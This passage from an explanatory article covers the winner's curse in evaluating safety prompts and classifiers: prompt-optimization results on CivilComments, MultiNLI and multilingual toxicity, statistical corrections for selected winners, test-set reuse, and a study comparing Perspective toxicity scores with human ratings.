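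The econometrician Halbert White devised this test, the Reality Check, for financial forecasts. In *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000), he compared 3,654 models for predicting daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. The best one got the direction of the market right 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for a simple benchmark. The p-value would have been 0.0036 if that model had been the only one tried, but it was 0.204 after accounting for the search.

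Marchenko and Somov ran the check on two more benchmarks. One is MultiNLI, which is unrelated to safety. Its task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and its groups are ten genres of text. The other is a toxicity test in six languages. Gains are in percentage points of worst-group balanced accuracy.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Multilingual toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
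| Best gain | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Chance baseline | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 95th percentile of chance gains | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| p-value | 0.74 | 0.014 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the average lucky winner would. Only the MultiNLI gain is clearly larger than chance.

Scoring all prompts on the same draw matters because the prompts then have some of their chance error in common, as the proposals in a self-rewriting loop do. A rough calculation that treats the 33 MultiNLI prompts as independent gives a baseline of about 2.0 points instead of 1.4.

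A p-value of 0.74 doesn't prove that the best CivilComments prompt is useless. The check treats every prompt as equal to the original, even those that are worse, which can make it harder for a good one to pass. But on the whole test, without any groups, no prompt was significantly better than the original either, and five were significantly worse. The best gain in balanced accuracy was 0.7 points, against a chance baseline of 0.8.

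Thirty-one of the 36 prompts significantly changed the classifier's accuracy on whichever class it handled worse, toxic or harmless comments. Fourteen raised that accuracy and 17 lowered it. The prompts mostly reduced either missed toxic comments or false alarms while increasing the other.

An optimizer could also have found a better prompt but failed to return it. Marchenko and Somov checked for this in the 12 multilingual toxicity runs. On average, the best candidate in a run's archive appeared to beat the returned prompt by 2.1 points. When they chose the candidate on one half of the test set and measured it on the other, the advantage was −0.1 points, so the apparent advantage was another case of the winner's curse.

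### A gain that the worst-group figure hides

On multilingual toxicity, the worst-group figure was off in the opposite direction, understating the gain on Amharic. The starting prompt did worst on Amharic, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. One GEPA prompt raised this to 78.2%, a significant gain of 6.1 points. With the same prompt, German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the lowest-scoring language. The worst-group figure therefore rose by only 2.4 points, from 72.1% to 74.5%, which is within the range of chance.

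The worst-group gain cannot exceed the gain on the group that started worst, because the new worst-group score is at most that group's new score. The two gains are equal only if the same group stays at the bottom, as it did on MultiNLI for every prompt.

Choosing Amharic because it scored lowest on this test could itself inflate the measured gain. Marchenko and Somov estimate that bias at less than a twentieth of the gain, and they had named Amharic as the likely worst language before collecting the data. The 6.1-point gain may still be somewhat too high because it is the largest of nine. The next section covers corrections for this.

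The improvement also came from more than added strictness. The starting prompt caught 59.9% of toxic Amharic comments and the GEPA prompt caught 85.0%, but false alarms rose from 15.7% to 28.6% of harmless comments. Extra strictness alone achieved less in one of the hand-edited prompts, which caught only 76.1% of the toxic comments with a slightly higher false-alarm rate of 29.8%.

Which figure to use depends on the aim. A second GEPA prompt raised Amharic by 5.5 points and the minimum across all six languages by 3.4. Someone who wants the highest minimum would prefer this prompt, while someone who wants to help Amharic speakers would prefer the one with the 6.1-point gain. Reporting only the minimum leaves out this choice, and reporting only Amharic leaves out the 3.2-point drop in German, which isn't significant after correcting for six languages but may still be real.

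### Seventeen gains become none

The number of groups, which usually depends on the benchmark's design, also affects the result. To isolate its effect, Marchenko and Somov kept the MultiNLI examples and the model's answers the same but shuffled the examples into random groups of equal size. On the whole test, 17 of the 22 optimized prompts were significantly better than the original, but none were with ten random groups.

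The prompts and the average size of the differences stayed the same. But each group now held a tenth of the examples, and margins of error grow roughly with the square root of the number of groups, so they were about three times as wide. With the ten real genres, two gains were significant. Finding no significant gain for the worst group may therefore mean only that the evaluators divided the test too finely. On CivilComments and multilingual toxicity, no gain was significant with any number of random groups, so the regrouping didn't create false findings there.

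Comparing more groups can also make a system look less fair than it is. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a classifier tested on 5,000 people. The more groups they divided these people into, the more the measured gap between the best-served and worst-served groups overstated the true gap, even when the classifier worked equally well for everyone.

An ordinary bootstrap doesn't necessarily reveal the problem, because resampling adds a second round of noise to estimates that are already noisy. Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 100 equally well-served groups of 50 people, and their 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value, zero. Marchenko and Somov compare two prompts on the same items, so the noise should affect their gains less than it would affect a worst-group score quoted for a single system.

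More data per group helps with both problems. *WILDS* tripled the CivilComments test set to measure the worst group more accurately, and dropped one identity because it had too few comments.

### Gains that belong to one model

Four optimized prompts significantly improved results on the group that started out worst, two on multilingual toxicity and two on MultiNLI, where that group is a genre called "verbatim". Marchenko and Somov ran these prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the starting prompt, both models are about as accurate as Gemma and do poorly on largely the same groups. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, on the group that started out worst. Asterisks mark changes that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

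| Prompt and group | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Amharic | +6.1* | −3.4 | −2.0 |
| GEPA, second run, Amharic | +5.5* | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| APE, verbatim | +3.2* | −3.4* | −3.4* |
| GEPA, verbatim | +3.8* | −2.4* | 0.0 |

None of the four gains carried over. If they had been pure luck, new measurements should have been around zero. Three of the eight results are significant losses, which luck on Gemma doesn't explain. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the optimizers had fitted the prompts to Gemma's particular mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker for the Amharic prompts, because it depends on the difference between models, which includes a Gemma gain selected for being large.

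A comparison of all 25 optimized CivilComments prompts gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on selecting the best ones. Marchenko and Somov measured how much each prompt changed accuracy on the weaker class with both Gemma and GPT-4o-mini. The measurements were almost free of noise, with reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.96, yet the correlation between the two models was only 0.28, so the prompts had real effects on both models but the effects often differed.

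A chance gain and a model-specific gain therefore need different tests. Testing the prompt on new comments with the same model will reveal a chance gain but not a model-specific one. A model-specific gain may still be worth having while the model stays the same, but a company that replaces the model behind its moderation prompt has to measure the prompt again.

Other studies also find that transfer is unreliable. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized prompts among 11 models on a language-inference task, and accuracy on the receiving models fell by 1.4% on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually still beat the starting prompts on two other models, but by less. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers between models solving chess puzzles raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and two made no difference.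 The prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models.

### Seven checks

Marchenko and Somov propose seven checks for a reported worst-group gain:

1. Compare the prompts on the whole test, without groups, using both balanced accuracy and accuracy on the weaker class.
2. Repeat the comparison with random groups.
3. Report the number of prompts tried, the chance baseline and the 95th percentile of chance gains next to the best gain.
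4. Report how often the worst group stays the worst when the test is resampled.
5. State the number of groups and the margin of error at that number.
6. Report the gain on the initially worst group next to the worst-group gain.
7. Run the prompt on a second model.

The first six checks need only existing predictions. The chance baseline needs them from every prompt compared, so a developer who saved only the winning prompt's predictions can't compute it. The seventh check needs new queries, which cost less than $2.50 per benchmark in this study. All seven checks treat the human labels as correct.

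Before optimizing any prompts for multilingual toxicity, Marchenko and Somov used a few hand-edited ones to estimate how much a prompt could gain by chance. They predicted in writing that no prompt would gain more than 3.1 points, but the best gained 3.4. The optimized prompts disagreed with the original on about twice as many comments as the hand-edited ones did, so they could gain more by chance. The limit calculated from the optimized prompts themselves was 4.4 points, and the prediction would have held with that limit. Marchenko and Somov still counted it as a failure, one of nine among their 18 written predictions.

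## Statistical corrections for a selected winner

The Reality Check tests whether a search could have produced its best result by luck. It doesn't estimate how much of the winner's gain is real, which is usually what a developer about to deploy the winner wants to know. Much of the work on this estimate comes from economics and from companies that run experiments on their own websites.

In an A/B test, a company shows a new version of a page to a random group of users and the old version to the rest, then launches the new version if it does significantly better. The measured gains from a year's launches add up to more than the real improvement. Suppose a company tests 100 useless changes, measures each with a standard error of 1 point, and launches any with a measured gain above 1.65 points. About five pass by luck, and their measured gains total about 10 points.

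Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, worked out a correction for such totals at Airbnb. If a change has a true effect μ and a standard error σ, and the company launches it only when the measured effect exceeds K, its expected contribution to the excess is

σ φ((K − μ)/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Nobody knows μ, so the correction puts the measured effect in its place. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, point out that this works for the sum over a group of changes but not for any single one.

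Deng and colleagues also measured the bias directly, using 1,026 experiments that one product team ran at Microsoft. They randomly split each experiment's users into two halves, which gave them two runs of the same experiment. In the first half, 168 experiments had a p-value below 0.1. The effects of those 168 were generally closer to zero in the second half, which had not been used to select them. The shrinkage was larger in experiments with fewer than twenty million users and nearly disappeared for the largest effects.

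### Twenty interventions

The corrections can be compared on one example, in which a developer tests twenty safety interventions, such as different system prompts. The true gains are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the developer measures each with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

The measured gains then have a variance of 4 + 9 = 13 and a standard deviation of 3.6. The largest of twenty normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the largest measured gain is about 6.7 points. The reliability is 4/13, so only about 2.1 of those points are real. The usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value, runs from 0.9 to 12.6. This interval excludes zero, so a developer who ignored the other nineteen interventions would call the result significant.

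### Fresh data and split data

The simplest correction is to measure the winner again on new items. With as many new items as before, the second measurement averages 2.1 points and has a standard error of 3. This correction requires no assumption about how the true gains vary or how the developer chose the winner, as long as the new items come from the same source and did not influence the choice.

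If there are no new items, the developer can split the old ones, choosing an intervention on one half and measuring it on the other. Each half has a standard error of 4.2 points instead of 3. The best intervention on the selection half shows an improvement of 8.8 points there, of which 1.6 are real, and an average improvement of 1.6 points on the other half. The second estimate is unbiased, but the chosen intervention is worse than the one the developer would have picked using the full data. Its real improvement is 1.6 points instead of 2.1, a loss of nearly a quarter. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 8.3 points.

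Splitting the data caused a similar loss in a simulation based on real data. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) developed corrections that use all the data for both choosing and measuring, and compared them with splitting. They used data from JOBSTART, a trial of job training for American high-school dropouts at 13 sites. When they picked the best site using only half the data, the true effect of the chosen site was $514, or 26%, lower than when they used all of it.

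A developer can avoid that loss by deploying the intervention that scores best on all the data and reporting the split estimate. The reported figure of 1.6 is then slightly too low on average, which is a safer error than reporting 6.7. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results, a procedure called cross-fitting, makes the figure less noisy.

Held-out data is most expensive when failures are rare. If a model fails on 3% of prompts, the standard error of the measured rate on n prompts is

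√(0.03 × 0.97 / n),

which is 1.2 points for 200 prompts. The developer expects to see six failures and could easily see three or nine. Suppose an intervention halves the true rate to 1.5%. With 200 separate prompts for each version, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of 1.5 points, as large as the improvement itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 1,500 prompts per version. Running both versions on the same prompts reduces that number if they tend to fail on the same ones.

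Splitting 200 prompts in half makes a real improvement harder to detect. A model with a 3% failure rate has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 100 held-out prompts, so even a perfect result barely rules out that the intervention did nothing. At the same failure rate, the 64-item audit of self-rewriting loops would typically find only two failures.

### Shrinking toward a prior

Shrinkage uses all the data and needs no second measurement. If the true gains are normally distributed around zero, the shrinkage formula from the first section multiplies each measured gain by its reliability, τ² / (τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of the true gains and s² is the variance of the measurement error. In the example, the corrected estimate is 4/13 of the measured 6.7 points, or 2.1 points. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 1.7, which gives a 95% interval from −1.2 to 5.3. This interval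 is just over half as wide as the conventional one because the prior (the assumed distribution of true gains) adds information.

A wrong prior produces a wrong estimate. For the same winner, a developer who assumed that true gains had a spread of 4 points would report 4.3, and one who assumed a spread of 1 would report 0.7. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), published by Amazon, explains that standard estimates from A/B tests can overstate what a product group has achieved and so distort how a company divides its resources, and that Bayesian estimates avoid this when the prior is correct.

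Another approach, empirical Bayes, estimates the prior from the data. The variance of the measured gains should be τ² + s², so subtracting the known s² leaves an estimate of τ². In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse”*, a reply to a question about the Airbnb work, the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends a multilevel model, which estimates the spread and the individual effects together. With twenty interventions, though, the estimate of τ² has a standard error of about 4.2 when the true value is 4. About one time in six, the estimate is zero or negative, and the formula then shrinks every gain to zero. Results from earlier interventions would improve the estimate if those interventions resemble the present ones.

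Tweedie's formula removes the need to specify the prior at all. If the errors are normal, then

expected true gain = x + s² × l′(x),

where l′(x) is the slope, at x, of the logarithm of the density of measured gains. If measured gains are becoming rarer at x, the slope is negative and the estimate moves down. In the example, the measured gains follow a normal distribution with variance 13, so the slope at 6.7 is −6.7/13 and the formula again gives 2.1. The difficulty is that the winner lies at the very edge of the data, where there are few other results from which to estimate a slope. Deng and colleagues add that the simple version fails when experiments differ in size, as theirs did.

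The shape of the prior matters most for very large gains. Deng and colleagues found that the biggest effects in the Microsoft data needed almost no correction, which suggests that large true effects are more common than a normal distribution implies. The priors they proposed therefore included a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. For the winner's measured gain of 6.7 points, a normal prior and a Laplace prior with the same spread both give an estimate of 2.1. For a measured gain of 20 points, the normal prior gives 6.2 and the Laplace prior gives 13.6. A developer using the normal prior would badly underestimate a real breakthrough, but twenty results are too few to show which prior is right.

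A normal prior may give unreliable intervals even with a lot of data. Andrews and colleagues simulated the choice of neighbourhoods with good prospects for children in 50 American commuting zones, using estimates for many small districts. The share of empirical Bayes intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1% to over 80% across the zones, and it was lower on average where the true values departed further from a normal distribution.

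### Intervals that allow for the selection

One can correct the winner's score without assuming a prior by finding which true values would plausibly produce that score, given that the intervention won. An intervention that measures 6.7 when the next best measures 5.1 could have won only by scoring above 5.1, so its score comes from a normal distribution with everything below 5.1 cut off. Andrews and colleagues estimate the true value as the one at which the observed score would be the median of this truncated distribution. The lower and upper ends of their 95% interval are the true values that would put the observed score at the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles.

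With those scores, which are about average for the best and second best of twenty, the estimate is 4.0 points and the interval runs from −13.7 to 12.2. This is called a conditional interval because its 95% guarantee holds separately for each intervention that might win. The drawback is that the results are extremely sensitive to close finishes. If the runner-up had measured 6.5 instead of 5.1, the estimate for the same winner would be about −20 points, because a score that only just clears the cutoff is compatible with almost any low true value.

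The projection interval, at the other extreme, widens the intervals of all twenty interventions so that, 95% of the time, every one contains its true value. The winner's interval therefore contains its true value at least 95% of the time, whichever intervention wins. For twenty independent measurements, each interval must extend 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so the winner's runs from −2.3 to 15.8, still centred on the inflated estimate of 6.7.

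Andrews and colleagues recommend a hybrid by default. They first compute a projection interval at the stricter 99.5% level, then apply the conditional method assuming the true value lies inside that interval. In the example, the hybrid estimate is again 4.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 12.4. With the close finish, the hybrid estimate would be about −4 instead of −20.

| Method | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
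|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.7 | 0.9 to 12.6 |
| Split in half (average result) | 1.6 | −6.7 to 9.9 |
| Shrinkage with the correct prior | 2.1 | −1.2 to 5.3 |
| Conditional | 4.0 | −13.7 to 12.2 |
| Projection | 6.7 | −2.3 to 15.8 |
| Hybrid | 4.0 | −4.1 to 12.4 |

All the corrected intervals include zero. The conditional and hybrid estimates are higher than the shrinkage estimate because they don't use the fact that most interventions in this example do little.

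The hybrid's guarantee is weaker than the conditional one. It holds on average over repetitions of the whole contest, whoever wins, and *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) stresses that this average implies nothing about any particular winner. A weak intervention wins only when it is very lucky, so its interval may be wrong most of the times it wins, while correct intervals for stronger winners keep the average at 95%. The difference may matter to someone who will deploy one specific prompt, but in the neighbourhood data the conditional intervals were 21.5 percentile points wide on average, compared with 3.6 for the hybrid intervals and 1.1 for the uncorrected ones.

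These corrections can also show that a disappointing replication was not caused by the winner's curse. One JOBSTART site, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings over two years by more than $6,500, and the US Department of Labor tried to copy its programme at 12 other sites. Earnings at those sites fell by $1,135, which was within the margin of error of zero. San Jose had been so far ahead of the other JOBSTART sites that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3, and the results at the new sites fell outside the range that the corrected estimates predicted. Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors from incomplete reports, but they judge that plausible errors in the reconstruction wouldn't change the conclusion. The programme probably did work in San Jose and failed to transfer, perhaps because the new sites lacked its close ties with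 local employers.

### The zoom correction

The conditional and hybrid methods assume that measurement errors are roughly normal and that their correlations are known. This is often a reasonable approximation for average scores on large test sets, but less so for a handful of rare failures. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a method that requires only a limit on how often each measurement is wrong by a given amount. The errors may be correlated across candidates in any way, as they are when a developer scores several prompts on the same items.

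The zoom correction starts from the projection idea but saves width by nearly ignoring candidates that had no real chance of winning. Its simplest version works through the candidates from the worst upwards:

1. Compute how wide the intervals must be for all remaining candidates to be covered at once.
2. If the worst remaining candidate trails the winner by no more than four times that half-width, stop and use the half-width for the lower end of the winner's interval.
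3. Otherwise drop that candidate, set aside a little of the allowed error for it, and repeat.

The upper end uses a similar rule with a cutoff of twice the half-width. When one candidate is far ahead of the rest, the interval approaches the ordinary uncorrected one.

For the twenty interventions, the half-width is about 9.1 points, so the zoom procedure would drop a candidate only if it trailed the winner by more than 36 points. The worst candidate trails by about 13, so none are dropped and the zoom interval is the same as the projection interval, −2.3 to 15.8. Candidates in safety work are often this close together, and in those cases the zoom procedure doesn't narrow the interval.

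The method also gives a set of candidates that probably contains the truly best one. In the example, the set contains all twenty because each is within 18 points of the winner. With more data, the set can exclude some candidates. Zrnic and Fithian applied the method, at a 90% confidence level, to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. For one measure of strength, the Bradley-Terry score, the zoom correction left one possible best model, while the standard method left two. For plain win rates, the zoom correction left six instead of nine.

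Zrnic and Fithian found that the hybrid usually gives the narrowest intervals when the errors are normal with known correlations, though the zoom correction often comes close. They suggest using a zoom interval as the hybrid's first step when many candidates are clearly inferior. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) also found that hybrid intervals were narrower on average than those from an earlier method of Zrnic and Fithian in every setting it simulated.

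### SIREN, a correction for tuned prompts

Prompt optimizers add a difficulty because each new candidate depends on how earlier ones scored. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose SIREN, a procedure that avoids modelling the search by starting after the optimizer has finished and left a fixed shortlist of prompts. SIREN needs a pool of items that the optimizer never used.

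1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Score every prompt on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting more weight.
3. Average the prompts' held-out scores using those weights.
4. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the items many times, including the effect each item has on the weights.

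Picking a single winning prompt is unstable near a tie, where one item can change which prompt comes first, so the method uses smooth weights instead. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions, which are unrelated to safety, using eleven open models and two optimizers. They compared each reporting method with a reference value for SIREN's own weighted rule. The best prompt's score on the pool was 1.0 to 3.1 points above that reference on average, depending on the subject and optimizer, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points. On mathematics with random search, using the best prompt's score gave the right answer about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, compared with 42 for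 SIREN.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of those gaps comes from the methods estimating different things, rather than from the winner's curse. SIREN estimates the performance of a prompt picked at random according to the weights. With these experiments' settings, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5% against one that scores 30%, so every prompt on the shortlist has a similar chance of being picked. A developer who deploys the best prompt should expect to do better than such a random pick. Applied to the twenty interventions with the same settings, SIREN would report a gain of almost exactly zero, which is right for a nearly even random choice but too low for the winner's 2.1. Sharper weights would bring the estimate closer to the winner's performance but make it unstable near ties again. The results apply only to the finished shortlist, so they don't show how much a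 second run of the optimizer might differ.

### Reusing a test set

Sample splitting works as long as the held-out half isn't used for selection. In practice, developers look at a test score, change something and test again, and after enough rounds they are selecting on the test set. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does.

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that reusing a test set can make a worthless classifier look good, and proposed a way to protect the test set. A program holds the test data and compares each candidate's score there with its score on the tuning data. If the two are close, it returns the tuning score, which reveals almost nothing about the test items. If they differ, it returns the test score with random noise added, and it can do this only a limited number of times. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposed a simpler rule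 for competitions, in which the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

Blum and Hardt also described an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random answers to a yes-or-no test many times, learns each submission's score, reverses the answers in any that scored below half, and then takes the majority answer to each item. With 100 submissions on a 200-item test, the resulting answers should score about 71% on that test but would score 50% on new items.

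The evidence from large public benchmarks is more reassuring. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy on the new ImageNet test was 11 to 14 points lower, but the best models on the old test were still the best, and their advantage over weaker models was if anything larger. That advantage should have shrunk if years of reuse had fitted the models to the old images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared scores on public and hidden test data in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

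This reassurance doesn't carry over to small safety tests. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, and on a yes-or-no test of that size the random-guess attack reaches only 51.4%. Honest selection also inflates results less on large tests than on small ones. If 100 equally good image classifiers are each right 75% of the time and err independently, the best one looks about half a percentage point too accurate on 50,000 images. If 100 equally good prompts each have a 3% failure rate, the best one will typically fail just once on 200 items. Its measured rate is then 0.5%, which looks like an 83% reduction in harm. Real candidates tend to fail on the same items, so the true effect would be smaller in both cases, but it would still be larger on the small test. In the self-rewriting loops, scores were likewise far more inflated after selection on 16 items than on 256.

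Protected test sets don't solve this, because they have to add enough noise to hide individual results. On 200 prompts, a single failure moves the score by half a percentage point. Noise that hides a few failures would also hide most improvements in a harm that occurs 3% of the time. A small safety set is better saved for one final measurement.

### When a held-out split is not enough

All of these corrections assume that each measurement is right on average before anyone selects on it. If a scorer overrates a certain kind of output, splitting, conditioning and the zoom correction all leave that error in place.

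*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* shows that a held-out split can fail to remove selection bias when a predictive model does the evaluation. Suppose a team fits one model to half its data to choose a treatment for each person, then fits a second model to the other half to predict how well people will do on those treatments. The two models' random errors are independent, but if both fit a straight line where the true relationship bends, they overrate the same treatments for the same people. More data doesn't help, because both models converge on the same wrong line. Flexible models have a related problem, because techniques that keep them from fitting noise also pull their predictions toward zero where data is scarce. The paper constructs cases in which either kind of error produces an arbitrarily large spurious gain.

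The paper also tests a realistic case, an algorithm that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Published studies had reported employment gains of 22% to 75%. The paper simulates similar data in which no assignment can do better than a random one, and the usual evaluation still shows a gain of around 60%. This doesn't prove that the published gains are false. After learning of these findings, one of the teams behind the published studies produced new estimates that don't rely on a predictive model, and these supported a gain.

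With data from a randomised trial, the alternative is to use only people who happened to receive the treatment the policy would have chosen, and to give more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. This estimate is unbiased but noisy. Language-model developers rarely need it, because they can run the chosen system on held-out prompts and score its outputs. For a plain average of outcomes, as in an A/B test, a held-out split removes the bias, leaving only the scorer's errors.

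### When only the choice matters

A developer who has already decided to deploy one of the twenty interventions doesn't need to know its exact gain. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call the loss from picking the wrong option regret, and relate it to two ways of measuring the winner's curse:

(winner's score − winner's true value) − (winner's score − best true value) = regret.

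In the example, the winner scores 6.7 but is worth 2.1, while the best of the twenty is worth 3.7 on average. The score is therefore 4.7 points above the winner's own value and 3.0 above the best value. Picking the winner instead of the best intervention gives a regret of about 1.7 points. Correcting the score changes the first two gaps but not the regret, which depends only on which intervention the developer picks. Splitting the data raises the regret to 2.1, because choices based on half the data are worse. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that picking the option with the highest uncorrected score gave the lowest regret. For estimating the winner's value, cross-fitting worked best when the options were similar, and the uncorrected score worked best when they were far apart.

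Because the twenty scores have equal measurement errors, shrinkage multiplies them all by the same factor and can't change their order. With unequal errors, the order can change. If one intervention measures 7 points with a standard error of 5, and another measures 5 points with a standard error of 2, shrinkage reduces them to 1.0 and 2.5 points, and the second becomes the better choice.

The size of the gain also matters when the developer can choose to do nothing. If an intervention makes a model refuse more harmless requests, the developer might accept it only for a gain of at least 3 points. The winner's uncorrected gain of 6.7 points meets that threshold, but its corrected gain of 2.1 does not. Bias correction also usually makes the estimate noisier, and Berman and colleagues warn that the added noise can keep a developer from detecting that an option is better than the current one.

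## Toxicity filtering judged by a classifier and by people

Having people rate the same outputs can reveal a scorer's consistent mistakes, which statistical corrections don't remove. Researchers at DeepMind did this for toxic language in 2021, after filtering had brought the usual toxicity score close to zero.

### The Perspective API and RealToxicityPrompts

The score came from the Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, launched in 2017. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for how confident the classifier is that the text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service was free, and newspapers used it to moderate readers' comments. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that the API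 handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. They also found 29 papers that used it to filter training data for language models and 61 that used it to evaluate the models.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the *RealToxicityPrompts* benchmark on Perspective scores. They collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, taking equal numbers from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. A language model receives the first half as a prompt and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which Perspective then scores. The benchmark reports the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. For GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, that share was 88% on the roughly 22,000 prompts that Perspective rated toxic and 48% on the others.

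Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective's toxicity scores with their own judgment. They agreed with it on 88 of 100 web documents but on only 80 of 100 texts written by GPT-2. Jigsaw had trained Perspective on comments by people, so text from a language model was already unlike its training data.

### Filtering the training data and the outputs

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried three ways of making a language model's output less toxic. Their starting model had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

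For the training filter, Welbl and colleagues scored the documents in C4 with Perspective, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. These thresholds are very strict, since the paper considers 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for content moderation. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or higher, so Perspective rated more than 99% of the documents removed by the strictest filter as more likely harmless than toxic.

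The output filter used a separate classifier so that Perspective would not both filter and measure the outputs. This classifier was a version of BERT, a language model often used for classification, trained on the CivilComments data from the study of 36 prompts. The system wrote up to four continuations, one at a time, and returned the first with a BERT score below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score.

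The third method, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal activations during generation to steer the model away from text that a small classifier rates as toxic.

The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5.

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 63% | 28% |
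| Training filter at 0.1 | 56% | 20% |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter only | 31% | 5% |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 8% | 1% |

Adding PPLM to both filters left the last row unchanged. Welbl and colleagues noticed that stopping after 20 tokens sometimes cut a harmless word short, making it look like a swear word. When they allowed up to 100 tokens and dropped unfinished sentences, the two filters together reduced the figure on toxic prompts from 86% to 5%.

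At such low levels, false alarms could account for much of what remains. The benchmark looks for a single high score among 25. If a scorer wrongly flags just one harmless continuation in 300, and does so independently each time, it will flag at least one continuation for

1 − (299/300)²⁵ = 8%

of prompts, even if the model never writes anything toxic. A figure of 8% could therefore mean that some toxicity remains or that none does. Perspective can't settle which.

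### What the raters found

Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations from each version of the model. At least three of 49 raters read each one with its prompt and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity. Because high scores had become rare, Welbl and colleagues included extra high-scoring continuations in the sample and weighted the ratings to compensate.

Versions with lower average Perspective scores generally also had lower average toxicity ratings from the human raters. Welbl and colleagues write in a summary on DeepMind's website that human judgments largely matched the improvement. Much of the apparent gain was therefore real, including the part that came from using Perspective to filter the training data.

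The clearest before-and-after figures come from a smaller test that used tweets as prompts, some in African-American English and some in what Welbl and colleagues call White-aligned English. With the strictest training filter, the average human toxicity rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for the first group and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the second. Each average comes from 100 continuations and has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, so neither fall is clearly beyond chance on its own. After filtering, the raters found similar toxicity for the two dialects, but by the Perspective score, 22% of the African-American English prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation, compared with 14% of the others.

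The raters and the classifier disagreed most about the outputs that still scored high. As the interventions got stronger, continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 kept an average score of around 0.85, but their average human rating dropped to near zero. The end of that trend is uncertain because the version with all three methods produced only three continuations in the highest score band. But Welbl and colleagues conclude that after strong filtering, most of the outputs that Perspective rated as probably toxic were false positives. For example, a description of a spiced beer scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95.

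Many of the flagged outputs mentioned identity groups. Among continuations scoring above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% with the original model to 30.2% with the strictest training filter. For "muslim", it rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false positives and 34% toxic, with the rest unclear.

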